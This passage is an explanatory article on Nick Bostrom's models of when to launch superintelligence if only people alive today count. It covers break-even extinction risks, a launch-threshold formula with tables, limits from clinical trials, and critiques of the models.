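# How much extinction risk from AI is acceptable to people alive today: models of when to launch advanced AI

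## Why people alive today might accept some risk of extinction

Optimal-timing models of advanced AI are used to work out when, if ever, people should fully deploy a very powerful AI system that might greatly lengthen human lives but might also kill everyone. The system is usually either superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. The danger is that the system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers never intended, and too powerful for anyone to stop. The hoped-for benefits are largely medical, since an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the aims people want, might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

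Some of these models count only the interests of people now alive, and their results can look shocking. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), launching at once gives living people a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. His more elaborate models lead to more cautious conclusions, but in many of them the best choice is still to launch despite substantial risk or to wait only a few years.

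### Roulette or surgery

Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, as T. Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy do in the title of a 2023 article. The argument is that no sensible, healthy person would play, whatever the prize, so even a one-in-ten chance of human extinction should rule the project out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

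Bostrom argues that comparing AI development to Russian roulette uses the wrong baseline. Someone who declines to play goes on living, but everyone now alive will die without a very large change in medicine, whether or not AI is built. He writes that one could equally maintain that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year.

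He prefers to think of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation the patient can expect several more months. The risk of a fatal cardiac event on any one day is small, but the days add up. The operation may kill the patient on the table, and if it works it brings many more years in better health. Launch, the moment when advanced AI goes into full use, corresponds to the operation, and the ordinary run of ageing and disease corresponds to the heart condition. (Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment of launch, only a long series of deployments. He treats it as one event because the trade-off is easier to see that way.)

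The surgery comparison also applies to timing. A patient who waits for a more skilful surgeon might die before the operation. Similarly, delaying the launch of advanced AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying of other causes. So the decision depends on both how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly researchers are making AI safer.

The surgery analogy is imperfect in two ways. A patient consents only for themselves, whereas launching advanced AI would put everyone at risk, including people who would have refused. Humanity also continues after a patient dies in surgery, but a failed launch would leave no future generations. Whether that counts as a further loss depends on whose interests we include.

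### Whose interests count

Presentism is the view that only the interests of people alive today count. It adds up the interests of all living people, including strangers and small children, so it is not selfish. It is one of several views that philosophers call person-affecting, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

An impersonal view also counts people who may never exist. On that view, extinction prevents every worthwhile life that would have followed, and this loss could be far greater than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

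Derek Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* opens with a case in which people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Parfit asks whether that would be bad, and whether the people who chose it would have acted wrongly. The choice looks excellent if we consider only the length and quality of living people's own lives, but on an impersonal view it may be the worst choice anyone ever made.

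A person-affecting standard, which is concerned with effects on people, in practice counts only those alive today, even though others will surely be born next century. Bostrom (2003) explains why in *Astronomical Waste*. Any action large enough to change the course of the future also changes who meets whom and when, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. Two policies on AI would therefore lead to two different sets of future people. Hardly any particular future person would be better off under one policy than under the other, because under the other that person would never have lived. Bostrom makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which already exist and may become persons.

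### The quantities in the models

The mortality hazard, m, is a person's yearly chance of dying. If it stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m. Similarly, a die lands on six one time in six, so the average wait for a six is six rolls. A person with a one-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year will live another 40 years on average. In continuous time, the share of a group still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and adding up that share over all future years gives 1/m. Individual lifespans vary widely around this average. With a hazard of 1/40, half the group is dead after about 28 years, and more than a third is still alive after 40.

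Bostrom uses two annual death rates. Before launch, the rate (m0) is 1/40, where 40 is the rounded difference between world life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. After a successful launch, the rate (m1) falls to about 1/1,400, or 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. m1 is close to the current death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, and Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone at that rate indefinitely.

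He calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. The assumption is conservative about how good medicine could become, but less so about how quickly it would reach people, since the model lowers everyone's hazard at the moment of launch. The model also simplifies by keeping the hazard constant before launch, whereas real death rates start low and climb steeply with age.

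Extinction risk, written p, is the probability that launch kills everyone. If p is 0.1, each living person has a one-in-ten chance of being killed by the launch. p can be lower than the chance that the AI is misaligned, because some or all people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Bostrom notes that a person who accepts a given p could therefore accept a higher chance of misalignment.

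The discount rate, rho, is the yearly rate at which a future year of life counts less only because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one lived now. The rate excludes the chance of dying before then, which the mortality hazard already covers.

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life-year, is a year of life weighted by how good it is, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs. Health economists normally give a year in full health a weight of 1 and a year of illness a lower weight. Bostrom instead gives present life a weight of 1 and asks what follows if life after launch has a weight of 2, or even 10.

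### Where the idea came from

*Astronomical Waste* is known mainly for its impersonal argument. Bostrom estimated there that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even if all of them are biological. He argued that anyone who counts such lives should care more about reducing the risk of never colonising it than about starting sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

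In the paper, Bostrom also considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. For them, if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of some six billion lives (the population in 2003). He considered this loss roughly as serious as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but no reason to drop everything else.

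Bostrom then argued that we should assign at least a 1% chance to a breakthrough in life extension arriving in time for some people alive today. People alive today could therefore miss out on enormously long lives if a catastrophe kills everyone or if they die of old age before the technology arrives. A total utilitarian, who counts all possible future lives, should always choose safety over speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and he concluded that they should emphasise speed.

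His figures from 2026 give a sense of how far apart the two standards are. When the risk is already low, a year's delay costs the average living person about 34 expected years of life out of 1,400, and a percentage point of extinction risk costs 14. So to people now alive, removing that percentage point is worth a delay of about five months, against 10 million years on the impersonal reckoning. (The five months is a calculation from Bostrom's hazards and does not appear in his paper.)

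Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the impersonal and person-affecting perspectives. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of that chapter, Bostrom thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from the impersonal perspective, partly because machine intelligence would arrive sooner and be less well understood. The person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive today are likely to die within the century and advanced technology might save them. In its own commentary, *Superintelligence 27* cautions that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who hold the person-affecting view should start to fear extinction again, because they then have far more to lose.

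None of this yet specified how much risk to accept or how long to delay launch. Bostrom credits a short 2021 model by D. Binder with an early answer to the timing question. Binder weighed the background risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the level of the yearly background risk.

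A model designed for the survival of the species becomes a presentist one if its background hazard is changed from the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause to the chance that an average living person dies. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk at launch is 10% and another year's work would lower it to 9%. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. That gain easily justifies waiting if the background hazard is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, but not if it is the 2.5% yearly chance that an average living person dies.

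The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as a society grows richer, extra consumption adds less and less to people's welfare while extra years of life keep their value, so rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, applies similar reasoning to an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction for each year it runs. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. The tolerable risk is much higher if AI can also lower death rates, because people who are already comfortable have more to gain from longer lives than from more goods.

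Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on longer life from the start and then adds complications one at a time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised it that February in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026), as arguing that superintelligence that improves human health is worth pursuing even at a non-zero chance of killing the species. Few people who count only the living would disagree with this weak claim, since they already accept small risks of death for better health when they agree to an operation. The paper is contentious because the risks it finds worth taking are often far above zero.

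### What Bostrom's paper sets aside

The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom had planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but he writes in an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he dropped this to keep the length down and left it for future work, "which might never get done". He adds that deciding which timeline would be best all things considered would require including other important factors.

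He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the idea that people live in a computer simulation, aliens, trade between superintelligences, the moral status of digital minds, and infinite ethics (the puzzles that arise when the amount of value at stake is infinite). He thinks these are relevant and important, but that they are harder to deal with and would obscure simpler points. He calls the remaining considerations mundane, meaning that an educated modern person would not find them outlandish after accepting the technology as a premise.

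The results describe what would be good for living people under certain assumptions about medicine and risk. Bostrom writes that they do not by themselves support any particular policy. They can still matter to someone who rejects the presentist view, because almost every moral outlook gives some weight to the lives of existing people.

His wording is sometimes less cautious than his disclaimers. In the PDF he writes that, when both sides are considered, "it becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The forum version has "plausible" instead of "clear". In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom took the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

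## The highest acceptable risk when the choice is now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, developers either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Real developers have other options, such as waiting a year and testing the system further, but the two-option case shows how much people alive today would gain from a successful launch, and his later models build on that gain. The result is a break-even risk, the chance of killing everyone below which launching now gives living people a longer expected life than never launching.

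### The formula

If nobody ever launches, the average living person keeps facing the mortality hazard m0 and can expect another 1/m0 years. Multiplying by the quality of those years, q0, gives q0/m0. If someone launches now, everyone dies at once with probability p. With probability 1 − p they survive, the hazard drops to m1, and they can expect q1/m1 quality-adjusted years. Launching is therefore better when

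(1 − p) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

Dividing both sides by q1/m1 and solving for p gives

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

With 40 years of life left without superintelligence, 1,400 years with it, and the same quality of life either way, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. Launching is therefore acceptable even with only a 2.9% chance of going well, because a 2.9% chance of 1,400 years is worth 40 years on average.

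The break-even risk depends only on how much more valuable the rest of a person's life would be if the launch succeeded, counting length and quality together. If it would be twice as valuable, the break-even risk is 50%. At ten times it is 90%, and at 35 times it is 97.1%. The risk rises so slowly at high multiples that the exact lifespan makes little difference. Bostrom wrote in the comments on the forum version of his paper that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of risk. He derived the number from a young-adult death rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year, with most of the deaths due to accidents and other external causes. These rates correspond to lifespans of 2,000 and 1,250 years, and to break-even risks of 98.0% and 96.8%.

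The 40-year figure is also a rough estimate. Subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth slightly understates how long people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived infancy. But using 50 years instead lowers the break-even risk only to 96.4%.

Bostrom also works out a case in which launch raises remaining life expectancy by just 20 years, from 40 to 60. His results for both cases are below.

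| Life expectancy after launch | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Better quality of life raises the break-even risk a great deal in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top row, where the extra years alone bring it close to its ceiling. If launch adds 20 years and makes life twice as good, it is worth the risk for living people as long as the chance of extinction is below two in three.

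### Curing diseases or stopping ageing

If ageing remained untreated, a 20-year gain in life would require a large fall in death rates, although Bostrom describes it as a very modest assumption that might hold even then. Among adults, the yearly chance of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine halved the death rate at every age but did nothing about ageing, a 68-year-old would run the risks that a 60-year-old runs today, and people would gain about eight years of life. Going from 40 years to 48 gives a break-even risk of 17%. To add 20 years in this way, medicine would have to cut the death rate by more than 80% at every adult age.

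So the very high figures depend on stopping death rates from rising with age. A world that cured most cancers and prevented most heart attacks, but where people's bodies still wore out, would be near the bottom row of the table.

Forecasts of lifespan from the AI industry are ambitious but often fall well short of 1,400 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could double life expectancy to about 150, noting that it almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75 (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the second doubling might take only five to ten years (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). A 30-year-old who could expect to reach 150 would have 120 years left, which gives a break-even risk of 67% by Bostrom's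 formula. That is still very high, but breaking even would require a one-in-three chance of survival, compared with one in 35 for 1,400 years.

The 20th-century trend is weak evidence for a second doubling. Much of the first came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood. A child who survives diphtheria may live another 70 years, but an 80-year-old who survives a heart attack will probably die of something else before long. Demographers such as S. Jay Olshansky have argued for decades that gains in life expectancy will therefore shrink unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

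That argument does not refute Bostrom, because he assumes that superintelligence would find a way to treat ageing. But it does mean that past trends cannot support his figure of 1,400 years. The figure depends on the judgement that ageing can be solved, and that a sufficiently capable AI would solve it in time for people now alive. Someone could think this quite likely and still be far from certain of it.

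### If long life is late or uncertain

Bostrom's two-option model has no such uncertainty, because in it every launch that doesn't kill everyone cuts death rates, and does so immediately. We can relax both parts of that assumption using his hazards, although the results are not in his paper.

If treatments arrive ten years after launch, people go on dying at the old rate of one in 40 a year until then, so e^(−10/40), or 78%, survive to be treated. The average person lives 8.8 years during the lag and has a 78% chance of a further 1,400, for a total of about 1,099 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,099, or about 96%.

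Suppose a safe launch has only a 10% chance of ever leading to very long lives, and survivors otherwise live out their usual 40 years. It is then worth 0.1 × 1,099 + 0.9 × 40, or 146 years, and the break-even risk falls to about 73%. The table gives the break-even risk for other combinations.

| Chance that a safe launch brings very long lives | No lag | 10-year lag | 30-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
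| 100% | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| 10% | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| 1% | 25% | 21% | 14% |

In the model, more than half of all people die during a 30-year wait for treatment, yet the break-even risk falls by only three percentage points if the treatment is certain to come. Doubt about whether long life will come at all lowers it much more. By this reckoning, though, someone who gives long life only a 1% chance should still accept a one-in-five risk of extinction.

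To see why, take the case with a 10% chance of long life and a ten-year lag, and suppose that launch has a 70% chance of killing everyone at once. There is then a 27% chance that people survive and live about as long as they would have anyway, and a 3% chance that they get treatments that can keep them alive for centuries. They live another 44 years on average, so launching beats never launching. But three quarters of those 44 years come from the 3% chance of treatment.

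Longer lifespans make this worse. If we replace 1,400 years with a million, a 1% chance of success gives a break-even risk of 99.6%. With a billion years, a one-in-a-million chance gives 96%. The answer then depends mostly on the least certain number in the calculation, because assuming a long enough life can justify almost any risk, however unlikely that life may be.

Bostrom acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he says he is restricting himself to mundane facts because a person's expected remaining lifespan might otherwise be infinite both with and without AGI. Comparing two infinities would give no break-even risk. When a reader objected that he could just as well have chosen a lifespan of a million or a billion years, he answered that his fuller models do not always favour immediate launch, even for lifespans of a billion years. Those models give less weight to distant years,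 and a 3% discount rate alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 44%.

The assumption that every survivor benefits also underlies the claim in his conclusion that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%. Suppose that the AI is certain to be misaligned but has a 10% chance of sparing humanity. If survivors live 1,400 years, launch gives people 140 years on average, well above the 40 they would have without it. If survivors live only their ordinary 40 years, launch gives an average of four. The claim therefore holds only if a misaligned AI would still provide rejuvenation medicine, or at least let people develop it.

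### How quickly treatments could arrive

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for rapid progress. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. They are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that CRISPR comes from, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent holds biology back more than a shortage of laboratory time.

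He imagines an AI that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing laboratory robots. He thinks such an AI might make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into a single year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He presents these estimates as educated guesswork. He also runs a company that sells AI, so some caution is warranted, though the essay is specific enough for others to check its reasoning.

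Human trials may be the weakest step. New drugs spend a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, according to figures from OpenAI, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. Only 7.9% of drugs that enter the first phase of trials reach patients. Regulators account for a small part of the delay, since the US Food and Drug Administration now takes about ten months to review an application. Trials have also grown longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

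Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. Treatments with large effects get through trials much faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did in nine months. He expects a typical drug from powerful AI could go from start to finish in about a year.

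Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that he confuses a drug's chance of working with the speed of testing it. AI may raise that chance, but this does not shorten an experiment once it has begun. Doctors still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship temperature-sensitive samples between hospitals, however good the drug is.

A current trial shows how time is spent in developing a drug. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI, announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This scarring of the lungs typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest round of testing before approval.

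Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company identified the drug's biological target in late 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told her that AI has taken the company from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as nine months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". Recruiting the trial's 320 patients, at around 50 sites, will take more than two years, and each patient will take the drug or a placebo for a year. Analysis, paperwork and review will take most of another year. AI has sped up the part of the process that was already the shortest, as Asimov Press would predict.

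But rentosertib does not settle the dispute, since Amodei is talking about much more capable AI and much more effective drugs. If a drug fully restored scarred lungs, doctors could see it working within months in a few dozen patients, rather than 320. Drugs that only slow ageing would be harder to test because ageing takes decades, and Amodei himself says that researchers will need a faster way to test them. Bostrom's model needs treatments that make old people measurably younger. These would show results sooner, although doctors might have to wait many years to learn whether the effect lasted or the treatment caused cancer.

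Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people worldwide. The same obstacles would slow medicine after the launch of superintelligence, unless it could do without trials or persuade regulators to waive them. His two-option model leaves out this lag, but including it would change little, since even a lag of 15 years lowers the break-even risk only from 97.1% to 95.9%.

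Unequal access could matter far more. One reader of the forum version imagined that only the world's billionaires, some 3,000 people, would get the 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone alive, their extra life is about four hours per person, which lowers the break-even risk to roughly one in 80,000. Few people expect anything so extreme. Amodei notes that medicines, unlike many other technologies, usually reach the people who need them. Bostrom grants that expensive longevity treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide. The formula gives a treatment that reaches a tenth of the population the same value as a one-in-ten chance of treating everyone.

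### Longer lives without superintelligence

So far the alternative to launch has been 40 more years of ordinary life. But medicine will improve even without a launch, partly because of AI systems much narrower than superintelligence. The drug rentosertib is an early example. Zhavoronkov hopes that its target is involved in ageing as well as in lung disease, though he told Proffitt that the company still needs many experiments to prove it.

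Any such progress makes launch less attractive, because people have more to lose. If narrower AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50, and launch would raise it to 60, the break-even risk would fall from 33% to 17%. If launch offered 1,400 years, the same ten-year gain would hardly change the break-even risk. A treatment for ageing that arrived without launch would matter in both cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a treatment would arrive in time to give living people 1,400 years. Their remaining life expectancy without launch is then 720 years, and the break-even risk is 49%, even if launch is certain to bring long life to everyone who survives it. If the treatment is certain to arrive anyway, living people should accept no extra risk for the sake of longevity.

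Suppose a long life is possible but uncertain both with and without a launch. Let s1 be the chance of a long life after a safe launch and s0 the chance without a launch. If the long life is long enough to make the ordinary 40 years negligible, the break-even risk is close to 1 − s0/s1. Someone who thinks a safe launch would raise the chance of long life from 20% to 80% should accept a risk of up to about 75%. (The full calculation, with 1,400 years, gives 72%.) Imagining an even longer life has almost no effect on the acceptable risk, because the same life is also possible without a launch. This removes much of the trouble with million-year lifespans.

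The crucial question is then how much superintelligence would add to the chance of defeating ageing. Bostrom's two-option model in effect sets s0 to zero, and several readers complained about this. One asked why he had estimated nothing for biotechnology over the next 20 to 40 years, and others brought up cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods of cryonic preservation work, but very few people sign up for them. His later models include a medical breakthrough before launch, mainly as a reason to wait longer.

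Amodei's essay can support either side here. He expects the great acceleration to come from AI that can do all of a biologist's work, which would make s0 small if only a fully launched superintelligence could do that work. But a laboratory might use a very capable system for medical research alone, under tight control and without releasing it. Bostrom allows for specialised uses of AGI that do not require full deployment. If these are enough to treat ageing, people could have most of the medical benefit without the risk of a full launch.

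### When p is the share of people killed

So far, p has been the chance that launch kills everyone. Footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper defines p more generally as the expected share of the population that launch would kill, so the formula can also apply to disasters that some people survive. For example, a launch with a 50% chance of killing half of humanity would have a p of 25%.

It also led one reader to a disturbing example. Suppose we could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. The average across everyone would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have, so according to the formula we should do it. The reader thought nearly everyone would find this morally reprehensible. Choosing the survivors by lot, or keeping families and friends together, would not make it acceptable.

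The reader then argued that a 97% risk of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain, because the surviving 3% could have children and carry on much of what we value. So anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer the certain killing of 97%, and if that is an atrocity, a 97% risk of extinction is hardly worth taking.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, under the given assumptions, and that he had not meant to show such a risk was acceptable. The model ignores how years of life are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. He also gave two reasons why the cases might differ morally. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good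 by every measure. And a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years, which will trouble people who care about equality of outcomes.

His point about what the model shows is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the 97%. The moral distinctions are less convincing. "Allowing technological progress to continue" might describe a government that declines to ban AI research, but it is a strange description of a company that switches on a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone. The appeal to equality also has an awkward consequence. If unequal outcomes make the lottery worse, then killing the last 3% would be an improvement in at least one respect, since everyone would then share the same outcome. The reader admitted overlooking equality of outcomes but did not think it made the gamble acceptable.

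The formula doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the total of everyone's expected years. The presentist view doesn't require this. We could count only people now alive and still give extra weight to those who stand to lose most, or refuse to kill some people for the benefit of others. Either rule would forbid the reader's bargain, but it isn't obvious what either implies about launch, where everyone faces the same danger and nobody knows in advance whether they will be among the dead.

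## How long to wait for safer AI

The break-even risk of 97% comes from comparing launching today with never launching. It leaves out the option of launching later, such as next year, which could be better than both. In his second model, Bostrom assumes that extinction risk falls steadily while developers wait, but people keep dying at the rate m0. He then looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected life.

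### What one more year gains and costs

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of that risk, lowering it to 45%. Each percentage point removed adds 14 years of expected life (1% of 1,400), so the research adds about 70 years. During that year, one person in 40 dies and loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better.

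Now suppose the risk is already down to 10%. Waiting another year would cut it by a tenth, or one percentage point, which is worth an average of 14 years of life per person. But one person in 40 would still die during that year and lose a 90% chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 31.5 years across everyone alive. Launching now is therefore better than waiting.

As AI gets safer, a year of research removes less risk, and the people who die waiting lose more. The launch threshold, p*, is the extinction risk at which the gain from another year of research equals the loss from waiting, somewhere between 10% and 50%.

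### The launch threshold

If developers launch t years from now, the expected remaining life of the average living person is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) × 1/m1

p0 is the extinction risk of a launch today, and r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly fall gives r = 0.105. The first term is the time the average person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1/m1 years of life that follow.

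Write p for the risk at time t, which is p0 e^(−rt). Differentiating gives

E′(t) = e^(−m0 t) × [1 + r p/m1 − m0(1 − p)/m1]

The bracket does the same accounting as the examples above. For each year of waiting, people get one year of ordinary life and gain r p/m1 years from the lower risk, but they lose m0(1 − p)/m1 years because they may die first. Setting the bracket to zero and multiplying by m1 gives

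m1 + r p = m0(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

As long as the risk is above p*, waiting lengthens expected life. Once it drops below p*, waiting shortens it. The best date is therefore the moment when the risk reaches the threshold:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*)

If the risk is already below p*, the best choice is to launch at once.

With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 1 − m1/m0, or 97.1%, the same figure as in the now-or-never model. In general, the threshold is 97.1% multiplied by m0/(m0 + r). It falls to 69% if research removes just 1% of the risk each year, and to 19% if research removes 10% a year.

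The table gives the threshold at five rates of progress, followed by the best wait for five levels of risk today. Bostrom publishes the waits, and the thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69.3% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
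| 10% | 18.6% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One cell in the table differs from the web edition of Bostrom's paper, which gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk with 1% progress, the same as for an 80% risk. A reader who recoded the model pointed out that the correct wait is about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

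Bostrom's full table covers 49 combinations of risk and progress. The best choice is to launch at once in 19 of them and to wait less than ten years in another 21. He concludes that the best delay is usually modest unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. Short delays are so common in the table partly because three of its seven rows assume that research removes at least half of the remaining risk every year, which would be extraordinary.

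A launch after a short wait can still be dangerous. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, people would wait 9.4 years and then launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. At Bostrom's death rate, which is higher than the real one over the next few years, about a fifth of the people alive today would have died of other causes by then. Even so, the average life expectancy of people alive today would be about 910 years, compared with 700 if they had launched immediately.

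### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, the risk soon falls below the threshold, and further delay gains little. If it improves very slowly, many people die during a wait that makes AI barely safer.

For a 50% risk today, the formula makes launching at once the best choice if research removes less than about 2.3% of the risk each year, at a steady rate. At higher rates, the best wait rises to a peak of 9.6 years, at 7.6% a year, and then shrinks. For a 20% risk, the longest wait is 3.3 years, at about 24% a year. For an 80% risk, it is 20 years, at 2.5% a year.

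An uncomfortable consequence is that disappointing safety research can be a reason to launch sooner. Suppose people put the risk at 50%, expect 10% progress a year and decide to wait. After a year, the research has achieved almost nothing, so they lower their forecast to 1% a year. Their threshold for launching rises from 19% to 69%, so they should launch immediately, at roughly the risk they had just refused. Similarly, a patient who learns that no better surgeon is coming has less reason to delay an operation. But people would have to be sure that progress will stay slow, and one bad year is weak evidence about the next ten.

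Uncertainty about the rate of progress is a reason to wait. Suppose the risk is again 50% and progress will be either 10% or 1% a year. Waiting 9.4 years adds about 210 years to expected life at the faster rate and subtracts about 88 at the slower one. Waiting is therefore better for anyone who gives the faster rate more than about a 30% chance. People who could end the wait early if research stalled would need even less confidence.

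If the best choice today is to wait three years, then in this model the people alive next year would choose to wait two more. The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so they would have the same threshold and face a lower risk. The reader who recoded the model had also worried that the launch date might never arrive, because next year's population would still have 40 years left on average and might again decide to wait three years.

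For the same reason, people who disagree about today's risk can agree about when to stop waiting. Someone who puts today's risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 95% would both launch at 19% if they expected 10% progress. They would disagree only about how long the risk will take to fall that far.

### How much the exact numbers matter

Life expectancy after launch matters much less when waiting is possible than in the now-or-never choice, where million-year lifespans could justify almost any gamble. At 10% progress, the threshold is 6.4% if a successful launch gives people 60 years and 18.6% if it gives them 1,400. Even a billion years would raise it only to 19.2%, the value of m0/(m0 + r). Longer lives increase the value of a safe launch, but they also increase the value of making a safe launch more likely, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

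A figure like 8.1 months also makes the best launch date look much more precise than it is. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, waiting the recommended eight months adds less than a year to an expected life of 1,120 years. With a 50% risk, waiting 15 years instead of 9.4 would reduce expected life by about 4% and lower the chance of extinction at launch from 19% to 10%.

The reader who found the misprint calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% annual progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect 1,008 years of life, and by the formula the risk at launch would be about 6%. This small sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's table by at least four years.

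Strictly speaking, that sacrifice is outside the presentist view unless people now alive have a personal interest in humanity's survival. But it shows how much the short waits depend on giving future people no weight. Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers, and says he means the formal models mostly to illustrate general patterns.

### The same rule with a different hazard

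Binder's rule for the survival of humanity has almost the same mathematics. With h as the yearly background risk of extinction, the best time to launch is when

r p/(1 − p) = h

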